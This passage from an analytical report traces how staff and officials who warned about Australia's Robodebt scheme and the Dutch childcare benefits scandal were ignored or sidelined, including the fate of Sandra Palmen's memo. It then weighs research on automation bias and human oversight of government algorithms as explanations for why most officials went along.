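The union's evidence is useful because it came from people who heard from many workplaces, whereas Taylor could speak mainly about her own. But a union also defends its members' jobs and conditions, and Newman's description of turnover and absence could support a case for more permanent staff even if every debt had been lawful. These mixed aims may have made it easier for the government to dismiss the union's warnings as an industrial complaint.

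When the Commission reported in July 2023, the CPSU said the scheme had continued despite "serious and sustained warnings" from experts, among whom it included frontline staff. Taylor's emails alone show that some staff warned repeatedly. It is harder to say how many did, since most people who object at work do so in conversations or team meetings that nobody records.

### Quiet help and resignation

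Some staff dissented by giving recipients extra help rather than by complaining. The former compliance officer in New South Wales who lost marks for being too empathetic and letting calls run on was, by that account, giving recipients more help than the script allowed. An officer who spends an hour helping someone reconstruct old payslips may prevent a false debt without having to argue about the law. But this help depends on which officer takes the call, and the rule still applies to everyone else, including people who never ring.

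A witness who used the pseudonym Craig Simpson worked as a compliance officer from May to December 2015, covering the pilot and the first months of the manual programme. He gave the Commission a distressing account of how DHS treated people it believed to be in debt. He said he could count on one hand the cases he had handled that showed any sign of dishonesty, and that most people had accidentally failed to report their income properly.

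Simpson had read the files, and his evidence contradicts the ministers' talk of cheats. He may even have judged the recipients too harshly. Averaging could make a truthful report look like a mistake, so some of the people he remembered as careless had perhaps reported their income correctly. He left more than six months before the online platform opened, so everything he described happened while staff were handling cases by hand.

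In anonymous submissions that the Commission published just before its final report, some staff made the more serious claim that both they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal (Johnson, 2023). They withheld their names because they still feared repercussions more than three years after the government had abandoned the method.

These claims may reflect hindsight. By 2023 a court had declared an averaged debt unlawful and the Commission had spent months exposing the legal advice, so a writer could easily misremember an old feeling that the debts were wrong as knowledge that they were illegal. Taylor's emails are better evidence on this point because she wrote them at the time. The claim about the bosses is true of some senior officials, who had legal advice against averaging, but there is much less reason to think that a team leader in a service centre had seen that advice.

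The Mandarin reported that other anonymous public servants told the Commission they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some left the public service. Resigning ended their part in the scheme, but it also removed people who were prepared to object.

### Jeannie-Marie Blake's case

Jeannie-Marie Blake was a compliance officer during the scheme and gave evidence to the Commission. She was still working for Services Australia when she sued the Commonwealth in the Federal Court. She claims that she raised the "validity, unfairness and ethics" of Robodebt with her superiors and that they mistreated her as a result (Neilson, 2026, *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment*). The Commonwealth denies receiving her concerns about whether the scheme was lawful.

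Blake may have told her superiors that averaging was wrong without calling it unlawful. Compliance officers were not lawyers and tended to describe problems in moral terms, as Taylor did when she wrote of stealing. A manager can treat a remark about fairness as a disagreement over policy, which public servants are expected to put aside once the government has decided, but it is much harder to treat a warning that the department is breaking the law that way. Blake's word "validity" could also cover legality, and the court will have to decide what she said and to whom.

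Her claim also concerns her treatment over the Royal Commission, long after Robodebt had ended. In August 2023 she told The Mandarin that someone had warned her she could lose her job if she did not give "correct" evidence. She had also heard that speaking at all would leave her "resigned to staying in" her current level, with little chance of promotion. After she appeared, she felt that her workplace scrutinised her.

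If a court accepts this, the finding will be serious, because Australian law makes it an offence to punish a person for giving evidence to a royal commission. The warnings would also have come under a government that had set up the inquiry and publicly praised its whistleblowers, which would suggest that the pressure on staff did not depend on the ministers who had introduced the scheme. The Human Rights Law Centre's speaker at the UNSW event said that it was proud to act for Blake. No court had tested her claims when Neilson covered the lawsuit in late July 2026.

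### Warnings from officials with rank

Taylor, Simpson and Blake were all compliance officers, but their low rank does not seem to fully explain why nobody acted on what they said. Policy officers and lawyers at the Department of Social Services had made the same objection before the scheme existed. They were more senior, knew the legislation, and were employed to advise on it.

DHS and DSS officials discussed the idea in October 2014, at informal meetings with no agenda or minutes. The DSS officials reacted badly. In November David Mason, an acting director in means-testing policy, wrote that they would not support the proposal, calling it "flawed" because the law required DHS to assess employment income by the fortnight. DSS legal advice, which the departmental lawyer Anne Pulford had reviewed, was worded more cautiously: a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the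 legislative framework".

In January 2015 more senior officials took up the objection. Murray Kimber, a branch manager, said the proposal would need new legislation. On 16 January Andrew Whitecross, an acting group manager, strongly advised the deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, against it. He thought it was probably unlawful, would produce inaccurate results and would defeat the purpose of fortnightly assessment, which is to pay people when they most need the money. Finn Pratt, the head of DSS, did not remember receiving this advice at the time. When he read it at the Commission, he called it "excellent advice".

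DSS sent its objections to DHS a few days later. Jayson Ryman drafted a response, but he, Scott Britton and Mark Withnell all later accepted that it contained no sensible answer to the legal advice. Withnell instead rewrote the brief for the minister. The draft that went back to DSS on 23 January no longer mentioned "smoothing", "averaging", "apportioning" or the need to change the law, although DHS still intended to use averaging.

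DSS staff did some of the weakening themselves. Kimber wrote bluntly in a draft that the proposal fundamentally changed how the system assessed income and that neither policy nor legislation supported it, but the later version was milder. Catherine Halbert, standing in for Wilson, put the legal advice back into the brief but softened its introduction.

Scott Morrison therefore signed a brief on 20 February stating that the proposal needed legislative change, though it did not make clear that averaging was the reason. DHS replaced the warning with the promise of "no change" in the version for Cabinet. The DSS advice had reached a Cabinet minister, further than any compliance officer's complaint is known to have gone, but the scheme still went ahead. Holmes attributed the failure to give Morrison full and frank advice to the pressure for savings and to Morrison's own instruction to develop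 the proposal.

At this stage the people who knew the law and the people who could see the false debts were in different departments. Taylor had the files, but there is no sign that she knew of the DSS advice. Wilson and Emma Kate McGuirk of DSS had access to expert advice but claimed they did not know before January 2017 that DHS was using averaging. The Commission did not believe them. Both had attended a meeting on 9 March 2016 where Britton's slides showed how the scheme worked. Taylor had begun writing to her supervisor and the help desk around that time.

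Barry Jackson was acting head of DHS in January 2017, standing in for Campbell, when intense press coverage of the scheme began. Officials repeatedly assured him that averaging was a long-standing practice, but on 6 January he asked for legal advice on it. DHS had never obtained legal advice on the way the scheme used averaging. The Commission found that Campbell told officers to stop working on his request because she was worried that the Ombudsman might discover that the scheme was unlawful. Jackson held the department's most senior post during those weeks, so low status cannot explain why he did not get the advice.

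Later that month, McGuirk asked Pulford, one of the people at DSS behind the original warning, for fresh advice. Pulford helped to undo that warning by writing that averaged data could justify a debt as a last resort. The Commission found that this advice was wrong, that Pulford most likely knew it was wrong, and that pressure from McGuirk had influenced her. It did not find that McGuirk had dictated the advice.

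When the Ombudsman's office asked about the legal basis for averaging, Pulford told her colleagues that the 2014 advice fell within the request, but the Commission found that Wilson decided to withhold it. DSS handed over both pieces of advice on 1 March, after the Ombudsman had learned from DHS documents that the scheme had once been thought to need new legislation. DSS also gave the false explanation that DHS had adjusted the process to meet DSS's concerns.

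Two outside warnings came in July 2017, the month Taylor left. On 20 July the barrister Peter Hanks told a conference of administrative lawyers that averaging was unlawful. While he was speaking, a DHS lawyer in the audience emailed reports of the talk to Annette Musolino, who sent Campbell a summary that evening. Campbell took no further action. The other warning came from Tyson Fawcett, a senior director at the tax office, whose data made the scheme possible. He asked for an urgent assurance about how DHS was using the data, and asked it to "cease and desist" until he had one.

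An official's rank made some difference to whether DSS would seek legal advice. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at DSS, had doubted the legality of averaging since early 2017. Terry Carney's article strengthened her doubts in April 2018, but DSS refused her request to seek outside legal advice. By May a more senior colleague, Allyson Essex, had doubts as well. In July, while acting as a group manager, Essex ordered the advice, and Lumley instructed the department's lawyers to get it. DSS, which Campbell had run since September 2017, never had the resulting Clayton Utz draft finalised.

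## Dutch officials who objected and what happened to their warnings

The best-documented Dutch objection came from Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at Toeslagen. In March 2017 she told its managers that they had treated the CAF-11 parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Every member of the management team had her memo within about a day, but parliament did not see it for another three and a half years. In 2021 the finance ministry hired PwC to trace what had happened to the memo. The firm interviewed 38 current and former officials and ministers and searched the digital files of 53. PwC named only Palmen and the ministers in its report, so most of the people involved are known by their job titles.

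### Palmen's advice

Palmen came from the traditional part of the tax authority, where legal and technical specialists had an established role. Toeslagen appointed her in September 2016 to build a similar role for specialists there. She was the first to hold her post, and the teams that handled applications had almost no legal or technical expertise.

In late 2016 a member of the management team asked Palmen to review how Toeslagen was coordinating the CAF-11 file, improve the coordination where necessary and consider the legal side. The National Ombudsman had just opened an investigation after a lawyer for several parents complained that Toeslagen was taking far too long to decide their objections. Unlike Colleen Taylor in Australia, who had volunteered her complaint, Palmen was responding to a request from management.

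On 8 March 2017, Toeslagen lost its appeal to the Council of State over one CAF-11 parent's benefit. Palmen finished her memo two days later and sent it on 13 March.

She still thought the case against the childminding agency was strong, but she called Toeslagen's conduct towards the parents *laakbaar*, "reprehensible". In her view, Toeslagen had stopped their benefit on the wrong legal ground, without taking proper care or giving adequate reasons, and had ignored the rules on the burden of proof.

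Palmen also asked the managers how staff had been able to start an investigation without work instructions, and how they could have cut off 300 people in this way and then left objections unaddressed for two years. She asked why the management team had thought an appeal was worth the risk. The Ombudsman had asked to see the internal instructions, and Palmen had found no sign that any existed.

She advised upholding the parents' complaint and offering them compensation in a settlement that required them to give up further objections and appeals. She wanted the managers to rethink their procedures and put someone in charge of coordinating them. She also warned that the Ombudsman would be very critical, and that the matter would go up to the state secretary if the managers did not accept his recommendations.

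Palmen did not tell her managers that the fraud investigation itself was unsound, a conclusion a team leader reached only in 2019. Palmen's argument did not depend on that conclusion, because even a well-founded suspicion of the agency would not have entitled Toeslagen to treat the agency's clients as it did.

### What her managers did with it

The first reaction came on the evening of 13 March, when one manager wrote of being shocked by the effects of "our uncoordinated actions", predicted "an exceptionally big issue" and wanted to inform the director quickly. The same manager asked to change the sentence in which Palmen had written that nobody had involved her in the decision to appeal to the Council of State and that she would have advised against it. In the new version, Toeslagen could or should have made a different choice. This kept the criticism of the appeal but hid that the managers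 had not consulted their own legal coordinator.

The management team discussed the memo briefly the next day, at an away day without a fixed agenda. The minutes mention the lost appeal and several phone calls from the parents' lawyer, but not the memo. Nobody sent the memo to the team's secretary, who would have archived it. It also had no date, addressee, author's name or signature, so it did not look like an official document to anyone who came across it later.

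Gerard Blankestijn, the director at the time, told PwC that the memo had not really come as a shock, because the Ombudsman's questions had already made the outline of the case clear. He did not show it to his superior, the head of the tax authority, because he wanted to wait for the Ombudsman's findings. The head of the tax authority said the two had not discussed CAF-11 in March 2017, but Blankestijn recalled talking about the case and the Ombudsman's investigation, though not the memo, at their fortnightly meetings.

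Waiting cost the parents five months. The Ombudsman's report came out in August and made much the same criticisms as Palmen.

The managers did set up a working group to prepare talks with the parents' lawyer, and Palmen joined it. Its members disliked her proposed settlement because parents would lose the right to object or appeal. That concern was reasonable, since a quick settlement might have given some families too little. The group preferred to reopen each file and work out what each parent was entitled to, but under this plan parents again had to produce documents. The cabinet's decision in December 2020 to give recognised victims a lump sum was closer to Palmen's approach than to the group's.

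By 28 March the managers had further reason to think Palmen was right. The minutes of their meeting that day record that Toeslagen was carefully examining 48 appeals and had found a lot of carelessness. The talks with the lawyer still failed over the demand for evidence. At one meeting an official and the lawyer argued, and Palmen said she had interrupted them.

Participants later disagreed about whether the managers had rejected her advice. Toeslagen's chief legal coordinator, who took up that new post in November 2018, wrote in emails in 2019 and 2020 that they had. The managers of 2017 thought they had acted on it by starting the talks and reviewing how Toeslagen handled CAF cases. PwC found no formal rejection in the minutes. The managers seem to have accepted the less costly parts of her advice but dropped her main recommendation, to compensate the parents without asking them for proof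 again. Even the review was slow, and the staff working on it did not finish their new process charts until June 2018.

The tax authority's official position changed only slightly. In November 2017 its head told the Ombudsman that the balance in CAF-11 had tipped too far towards fighting abuse. He added that, after a reassessment, about half the parents still appeared to have no right to the benefit. Toeslagen was still using all-or-nothing recovery then, so the figure does not show that half of them had cheated.

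Palmen left Toeslagen in May 2017. The evidence points to a disagreement that predated the memo, not to her managers pushing her out because of it. Around the turn of the year, she had learned that they would place her function inside one of the organisation's four branches instead of directly under a member of the management team. Toeslagen had decided this only a few months after hiring her as its first legal coordinator, and it would put the post further from the people who made the decisions. She opposed the move, and it was one of her reasons for leaving. The managers asked her to keep attending the talks about CAF-11 after she had gone.

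### The search for earlier warnings in June 2019

The memo came up again on 4 June 2019, when a team leader told the state secretary, Menno Snel, that the CAF-11 investigation had been unsound. Snel asked whether anyone had raised doubts before. The chief legal coordinator left the meeting and phoned Palmen, who said she had written advice on the case and then sent the memo at 12.20.

Officials then tried to find out who had seen Palmen's advice in 2017. The chief legal coordinator reported hearing that Toeslagen's policy and legal staff had wanted to carry on with the case, and that one of the CAF-11 investigators had thought "they are all crooks". This was hearsay about events two years earlier. If it is accurate, some of the people who read or heard about the advice still presumed the parents were guilty.

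Officials were also writing a set of factsheets for Snel, and the sixth was to list earlier warnings. It went through five versions in just under 24 hours:

| Time | What officials wrote about the memo |
|---|---|
| 4 June, 13.50 | A specialist had proposed to the management team that it change how it handled the files |
| 4 June, 19.57 | They added Palmen's judgement that Toeslagen had acted reprehensibly, and noted that the memo had probably not reached the management team |
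| 4 June, 21.38 | The memo had not spread further internally, and the management team had taken no decision on it |
| 5 June, 07.20 | Much the same, with a note that talks with the parents' lawyer had failed |
| 5 June, 13.42 | The management team had neither put the memo on its agenda nor discussed it |

The last version was wrong. The 2017 director and three of the four other members of his team told PwC that they had discussed the memo. The members PwC interviewed said that nobody had contacted them for the factsheet, and some saw this as a missed opportunity to explain what had happened.

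By 7 June a sheet on another subject had replaced number six, and the set no longer mentioned Palmen's memo. PwC found no clear explanation. Interviewees thought colleagues had probably dropped the reference after concluding that the memo had never reached the most senior officials. They also said its contents were no longer news, because the Ombudsman and the Council of State had made the same points and the team leader's review went further. They were largely right about the contents, but Snel had asked whether anyone had expressed doubts earlier, and the memo showed that the tax authority's own legal specialist had.

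The head of the tax authority and the ministry's secretary-general, its highest official, both received the fourth version of the factsheet by email. The head of the tax authority recalled that officials had discussed it at a meeting on 5 June. The secretary-general was not at that meeting and did not remember reading the factsheet. Officials archived the draft set with a note to Snel, who said he had most likely not read it. PwC found no sign that any of the three had received the memo itself before mid-October 2020.

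On 5 June, a policy official who was trying to find out whether the ministry had ever received the memo asked a colleague not to share it further or put it in the ministry's document system. The official wrote that it was an internal Toeslagen document "that we would like to leave there". The exchange looked especially bad when it became public.

RTL Nieuws, a Dutch broadcaster, reported on the matter in June 2021, and parliament's finance committee demanded the emails. Alexandra van Huffelen, then the responsible state secretary, released them a day later with a letter (Ministerie van Financiën, *Parlementaire ondervraging kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2021). She relayed the explanation of the staff involved, who said they had wanted to reconstruct accurately what had happened to the memo in 2017. If a colleague had filed it during the search, they said, it would have been harder to tell whether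 anyone had filed it in 2017.

That is plausible, since the official was searching the same system for an old copy. It explains a delay of a few days, but not why a search done for parliament more than a year later did not find the memo in the system. One recipient of the emails wrote in January 2021 that it was now clear that colleagues had deliberately kept the memo out of the ministry's archives. The policy official's head of department blamed clumsy wording after many late nights.

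Van Huffelen wrote that she had no reason to doubt the staff's integrity. She regretted releasing isolated emails from people who could not defend themselves in public, and said the affair had made people in the organisation feel insecure. Her concern for them was fair, especially as some had yet to speak to PwC, but that also made it early for her to vouch for everyone involved.

On the evening of 4 June 2019, the secretary-general learned that a former Toeslagen manager had destroyed a personal CAF-11 file, apparently while clearing out old data under privacy law. The secretary-general messaged the head of the tax authority that this could look like a cover-up and that she wanted an investigation. The ministry's integrity office made preliminary inquiries and found no indication that the manager had deliberately targeted the file. The head of the tax authority then closed the matter, and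 PwC did not pursue it.

Later that month officials planned to invite "counter-thinkers" from Toeslagen, including Palmen, the author of the memo, to give a fuller picture of the period. They set a deadline of 19 June. Palmen told PwC that nobody had contacted her.

### How the memo reached parliament

Over the next year, people collecting documents about the scandal repeatedly came across the memo and decided it fell outside their search. In July 2019 RTL Nieuws made a freedom of information request for all memos and advice on CAF sent to the state secretary since January 2017. An official working on the reply thought of Palmen's memo but left it out because Palmen had addressed it to Toeslagen's managers rather than the state secretary. The ministry released the note that had accompanied the draft factsheets, but not the factsheets.

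In March 2020, days before government auditors published a report on CAF, the chief legal coordinator drew attention to the memo and Palmen sent a copy. An official asked her whether she had a version with a date and an addressee. She didn't, but she had photographed the file's properties, which showed that she had last changed it on the morning of 13 March 2017. The auditors decided not to use the memo. They were trying to establish when senior officials had learned of the problems, and had already concluded that those officials knew in February 2014, three years before Palmen wrote it.

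That conclusion is more damaging than anything about the memo because, if the auditors were right, the leadership did not need Palmen to tell them that something was wrong.

Palmen had another opportunity to raise her warning in August 2020, when the ministry asked staff to send in anything relevant to the questioning committee's work. She submitted her memo two days later, copying in two of her managers. Employees sent 31 documents in total, and the official who assessed them left hers out because it had not reached the deputy head of the tax authority or anyone higher. The committee had set that limit because it was investigating ministers and top officials.

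The same official was uneasy about this and called it a dilemma. The official wrote that doing nothing with what employees had sent in would also be "a statement", and that the committee might later ask why it had never received documents that could have helped it. The director responsible for the process replied that the ministry should provide only what the committee had demanded.

Each of these decisions was defensible on its own, but together they had a perverse result. Palmen's managers at Toeslagen had not passed on her warning, and officials then left it out of successive collections of documents because it had not gone any higher. A search limited to what reached the top will miss most of the dissent that managers blocked.

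Members of parliament learned of the memo through the dropped factsheet. The ministry gave the committee the draft factsheet in September 2020, and in mid-October members noticed that it referred to an internal memo about reprehensible conduct and asked for the memo. The ministry sent parliament a redacted copy on 20 October and gave the committee a fuller one on 28 October, in time for the November hearings, at which Palmen testified. The whole lower house received an almost unredacted version only on 4 December, after the hearings had ended.

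The redactions covered what the government called officials' "personal policy opinions", which it had long claimed the right to withhold from parliament. Ministers said that withholding them made it safe for officials to contradict their superiors. In this case it hid officials' objections from parliament, which could have acted on them. In January 2021 the cabinet said it would stop withholding information from parliament on this ground.

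The questioning committee complained that the ministry had not been generous with information. It thanked the officials who had offered documents on their own initiative. Some of these documents reached the committee only after the public hearings, with passages blacked out. Palmen later became state secretary for redress, which put her in charge of compensating the parents.

### What PwC could and could not establish

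PwC's timeline is detailed and rests mostly on timestamped emails, so it is reliable on who sent the memo to whom. Before 15 October 2020, 24 employees of the ministry, the tax authority and Toeslagen had received the memo by email. PwC found no evidence that it had left Toeslagen before June 2019.

The reconstruction is less complete for conversations and paper documents. The 2017 working group kept no minutes, and its members disagreed about whether they had seen the memo. An email of 17 March suggests that they received it on paper, and PwC found one scanned paper copy, but the authorities had no data showing who printed what. PwC also could not find out who marked the two tasks about the memo as "completed" on the crisis team's list in June 2019, or what that person meant.

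PwC did not have access to every person and device. A member of the 2017 management team refused to cooperate, although PwC could search that person's mailbox. The employee who had been asked not to file the memo was too ill for an interview. Snel declined to let PwC look at his private phone, which he said contained no work correspondence. According to the appendices to PwC's report (2021), the ministry had wiped the secretary-general's iPad when she left, following its normal procedure. The contents of Toeslagen's shared drive were not searchable, so PwC collected only folders that interviews or other information had pointed to.

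The ministry had asked PwC to reconstruct the facts, and PwC did not judge anyone's behaviour. The ministry had also told staff it would not use the findings for disciplinary action unless there was intent or a suspected crime. That probably made people more willing to talk, but it means the absence of blame in the report does not clear anyone. PwC's explanation of why officials dropped the factsheet, for instance, comes mainly from the recollections of people who had worked on it.

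### Dissent nearer the casework

Palmen was a specialist who could send advice to the management team, so her experience does not show how Toeslagen treated employees who opened parents' letters or handled their applications. Pierre Niessen and other Toeslagen staff also raised the alarm, some of them with journalists or members of parliament, but PwC was assigned to trace one memo and said little about people in their position.

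Its findings do suggest that caseworkers were badly placed to make an objection like hers. Most jobs at Toeslagen required only a basic vocational qualification. Interviewees described a highly automated process in which staff often had to follow a strict decision tree, and said the law gave them little discretion. An employee could see that a result was harsh, as the staff behind the unrest of 2009 evidently did, without being able to show that its legal basis was wrong.

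In CAF-11, the investigators also did not share their findings on the agency with the caseworkers who handled the parents' applications, according to the team leader who reviewed the case in 2019. The investigators visited the agency in May 2014, but their report was dated 4 May 2016, so for about two years caseworkers treated families as suspects without a report setting out what the agency had supposedly done.

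In 2017, during the review of procedures that followed Palmen's memo, at least one Toeslagen manager wanted the teams doing the intensive checks to say what they needed, so that enforcement staff would no longer dictate everything from their "ivory tower". The comment implies that nobody had routinely asked these teams before.

A warning to the data protection authority achieved more. In April 2017, a month after Palmen wrote her memo, someone told the authority that Toeslagen was recording the second nationality of Dutch applicants in Excel files. The informant also suspected that Toeslagen was using nationality to choose whom to check. PwC does not identify the informant, but someone who knew about the spreadsheets had probably worked with them or spoken to someone who had. The tip led to an investigation by the authority, which confirmed both points in 2020 and ended in a fine. Toeslagen's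 managers could take no action on an internal memo, but they had to answer the regulator, even if their first answer was false.

Internal criticism could still succeed under the right conditions. The team leader who exposed the weakness of CAF-11 had started at Toeslagen only in February 2019 and, like Palmen, had a background in the tax authority. The team leader asked for the audit file and learned that there wasn't one, only more than 1,000 scattered documents, many of them duplicates. Some colleagues resisted. One argued in late May that the dates in the file were unfortunately wrong, but that there had been good grounds for stopping the benefits.

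Palmen and the team leader had similar expertise, and both raised their concerns with managers. In 2019 the director of Toeslagen took the team leader's concerns to the head of the tax authority, who ordered a proper review and brought the result to Snel. By then parliament and the press were asking about CAF-11 almost constantly, and the Council of State had ruled against Toeslagen again. The team leader's evidence was also stronger, because it undermined the investigation that Palmen still believed in. But in 2017 managers already had a lost appeal, an Ombudsman's investigation and their own lawyer's advice, and they did not take the matter beyond Toeslagen.

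## Why most officials went along

Colleen Taylor and Sandra Palmen put their objections in writing, but most of their colleagues sent the letters, took the calls and raised the debts, and left no record of objecting. Five explanations are plausible, and each implies that the inquiries should have found something different.

| Explanation | What the evidence should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Staff trusted the machine's output | They had few doubts until outsiders exposed the errors, and they questioned a computer's conclusions less than a person's |
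| They obeyed their superiors or feared reprisal | They had private doubts and spoke more freely once they had left or could stay anonymous |
| They lacked the information or authority to judge | Officials reached better decisions when they had the evidence and permission to use it |
| They believed the law required the result | They objected to harshness more than illegality, and changed course when a court did |
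| They thought recipients were probably cheating | They accepted harsh results most readily for groups already under suspicion |

More than one row could apply to the same official. For example, a compliance officer might have doubted income averaging but assumed that the department's lawyers had approved it, while also worrying about a poor performance review.

### Trust in the machine's output

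Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it against other available evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people working with flight automation followed recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Welfare officials can be tempted to do the same, because a debt calculated to the cent looks like the result of a careful process, and an official with a long queue has little time to redo the calculation.

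Some evidence also suggests that people correct harmful mistakes less fully when they think a machine made them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either AI or a person. When the score was too harsh, experts who saw the AI label gave revised marks that were 22 per cent further from the correct one than those who saw the human label. Both welfare scandals consisted largely of harsh errors that nobody corrected, although marking student work is very different from assessing a welfare debt.

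The experiments closest to the Dutch case found no evidence of automation bias, which here would mean sticking to an algorithm's prediction more often than a human expert's despite contradictory evidence. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three studies in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The last group were civil servants, who took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal. Participants read a prediction of how a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

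The study's participants gave an algorithm no more credit than they gave an expert, but this does not show that people are good at spotting errors. Participants also had the contradictory evidence in front of them and were free to use it, whereas Centrelink staff often lacked this evidence or the freedom to use it.

Trust in automation explains very little of why Australian staff went along. Taylor and her colleagues distrusted averaging from the start. "Everything we did was to avoid that as much as possible," she recalled in *The woman who exposed Robodebt*. The Mandarin reported that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the branch that devised the scheme, had reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing behind the proposal. Staff also raised the scheme's first debts by hand, before the online platform existed.

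Misplaced faith in automated results is a more plausible explanation in the Netherlands, where an official who opened a file with a high, unexplained risk score may well have looked harder for a flaw. But the model selected too few files for this to account for most of the damage.

### Caseworkers who overruled algorithms

Recent studies suggest that people who do similar work often disregard algorithmic advice. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child welfare workers meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Some teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of being removed from the home within two years. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings about 207 reports.

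The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they tended to explain it away, saying that the model gave too much weight to a family's history and did not account for context. The researchers found only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score. They also found that workers did not resist the tool on principle and used it when it seemed useful.

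Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found more benefit from a similar tool. In their randomised trial (n = 4,681), some child protection workers had an algorithm to help them decide which cases to investigate. These workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the predictions, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent. Grimon and Mills calculated that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

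Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave employment caseworkers forecasts of how long job seekers would remain unemployed, hoping the caseworkers would spend more effort on people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their beliefs and behaviour, but not in the way the researchers intended.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles on difficult questions about food assistance. Caseworkers without help answered 49 per cent correctly. The rest saw suggestions that looked like a chatbot's, and the researchers varied how many were wrong. On the easier questions, which caseworkers usually got right unaided, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by two-thirds.

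But the caseworkers also ignored good advice. On the hardest questions, they scored 22 per cent alone and 65 per cent when every suggestion was correct, so they still rejected many correct suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues think the caseworkers may have had trouble telling good suggestions from bad. The caseworkers helped applicants and had no power to decide claims. More than a third failed an attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main results because divided attention is probably normal in the job.

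Research is divided on whether people who monitor automated decisions intervene when the system is wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that Sele and Chugunova found monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. It also cites a study of a child welfare hotline where workers were less likely to follow the algorithm when its score was wrong.

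This variation probably depends partly on what the reviewer has besides the algorithm's answer. The Colorado workers had a report about the family, a meeting to discuss it and the right to reach their own conclusion. They covered about five reports per meeting. Robodebt's compliance officers had an annual income figure and a rule telling them what to do with it, and they worked in a programme that counted completed reviews.

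### Missing information and authority

This explanation applies whatever officials thought. Even a brave compliance officer who knew the law would have struggled to correct an averaged debt without pay records. According to the podcast about Taylor, management told compliance officers to stop looking at the files of people on welfare. Dutch officials mainly lacked the authority to act on what they could see.

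DHS could still get a case right when officials had evidence and permission to use it. In the clearest example, the department recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt with other evidence after she sued, and the debt fell to nil. Under the old system, officers had routinely found out from employers when people had earned their money.

Academic case studies also focus on how the organisations worked. Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak (2023), in *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy*, treated the Dutch affair as a case of citizens losing access to their rights in a bureaucracy built on linked information systems. The employee who answers the phone in such a bureaucracy may not have caused an error and may be unable to fix it. That describes Toeslagen's call handlers better than the officials who rejected a contract for lacking a postcode.

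*Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* (Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2022) treats Robodebt as a combination of software and the organisation around it, which is a better approach than blaming the software alone. But it was published before the Royal Commission obtained the department's internal documents, so most of what is now known about the department's managers was not yet available.

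Lack of information and authority is the best-supported reason why frontline staff applied the wrong result, but it does much less to explain why so many apparently kept quiet. An officer who could not cancel a debt could still tell a team leader that the debt was false, as Taylor did. Nor does it explain the conduct of more senior officials. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at DHS, had a tribunal ruling against averaging and did not read it. Palmen's managers had a full legal analysis and dropped its main recommendation.

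### Ben Green's case against human oversight rules

A law that requires officials to review decisions may do harm if they cannot correct the bad ones. Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggested that people mostly could not. The policies therefore let governments adopt faulty systems by promising human oversight, and made it easier for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for them.

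Green instead wanted the agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to produce evidence that any proposed human check worked. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

In an experiment that supports his pessimism, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Participants were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The EU Policy Lab (2025), reporting on the same study, added that fair advice reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of participants' own prejudices. None of the participants were public officials, but there is no obvious reason to expect officials to be much better at noticing a biased system from its individual recommendations.

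Robodebt's manual step of February 2017, which Alan Tudge wanted partly to restore public confidence in the scheme, is close to what Green feared.

The child welfare studies are the main evidence against a general version of Green's claim. Workers in those studies used their own judgement, and in the trial by Grimon and Mills the results were good. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes a middle position, treating oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. On that view, whether a human check works depends on things like workload and authority, which an agency can change. This is compatible with Green's demand for evidence, since a good check would pass his test.

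*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on oversight for usually focusing on the professional using the system and neglecting the person affected by the decision. The criticism is fair for both scandals. In Robodebt, a better screen for the compliance officer would not have helped a former recipient who never got the letter. Dutch parents needed to know which document was missing more than they needed an official with better training in algorithms.

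Green's remedy relies on agencies to describe their systems honestly. A public review might have stopped Robodebt if it had included DHS's 2014 comparison of averaged and manually calculated debts, but an agency prepared to mislead Cabinet could also mislead reviewers.

### Belief that the law required it

Dutch officials had good reason to believe that all-or-nothing recovery was lawful. The Council of State upheld it for years, and caseworkers could not overrule the Council. The staff who complained in 2009 do not seem to have claimed that the work instruction was illegal, which is consistent with this belief.

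But the courts approved only part of what Toeslagen did. No law required officials to stop benefits for every client of a suspected agency, or to presume serious fault from the size of a debt. Both were internal practices, and officials who believed the law required them had probably learned this from a superior.

Robodebt's staff had no court ruling to rely on, but they had reasons to assume the scheme was lawful. It had been in the federal Budget, ministers defended it, and the Ombudsman seemed to accept it in a 2017 report. Compliance officers probably never saw the legal advice and tribunal decisions against it.

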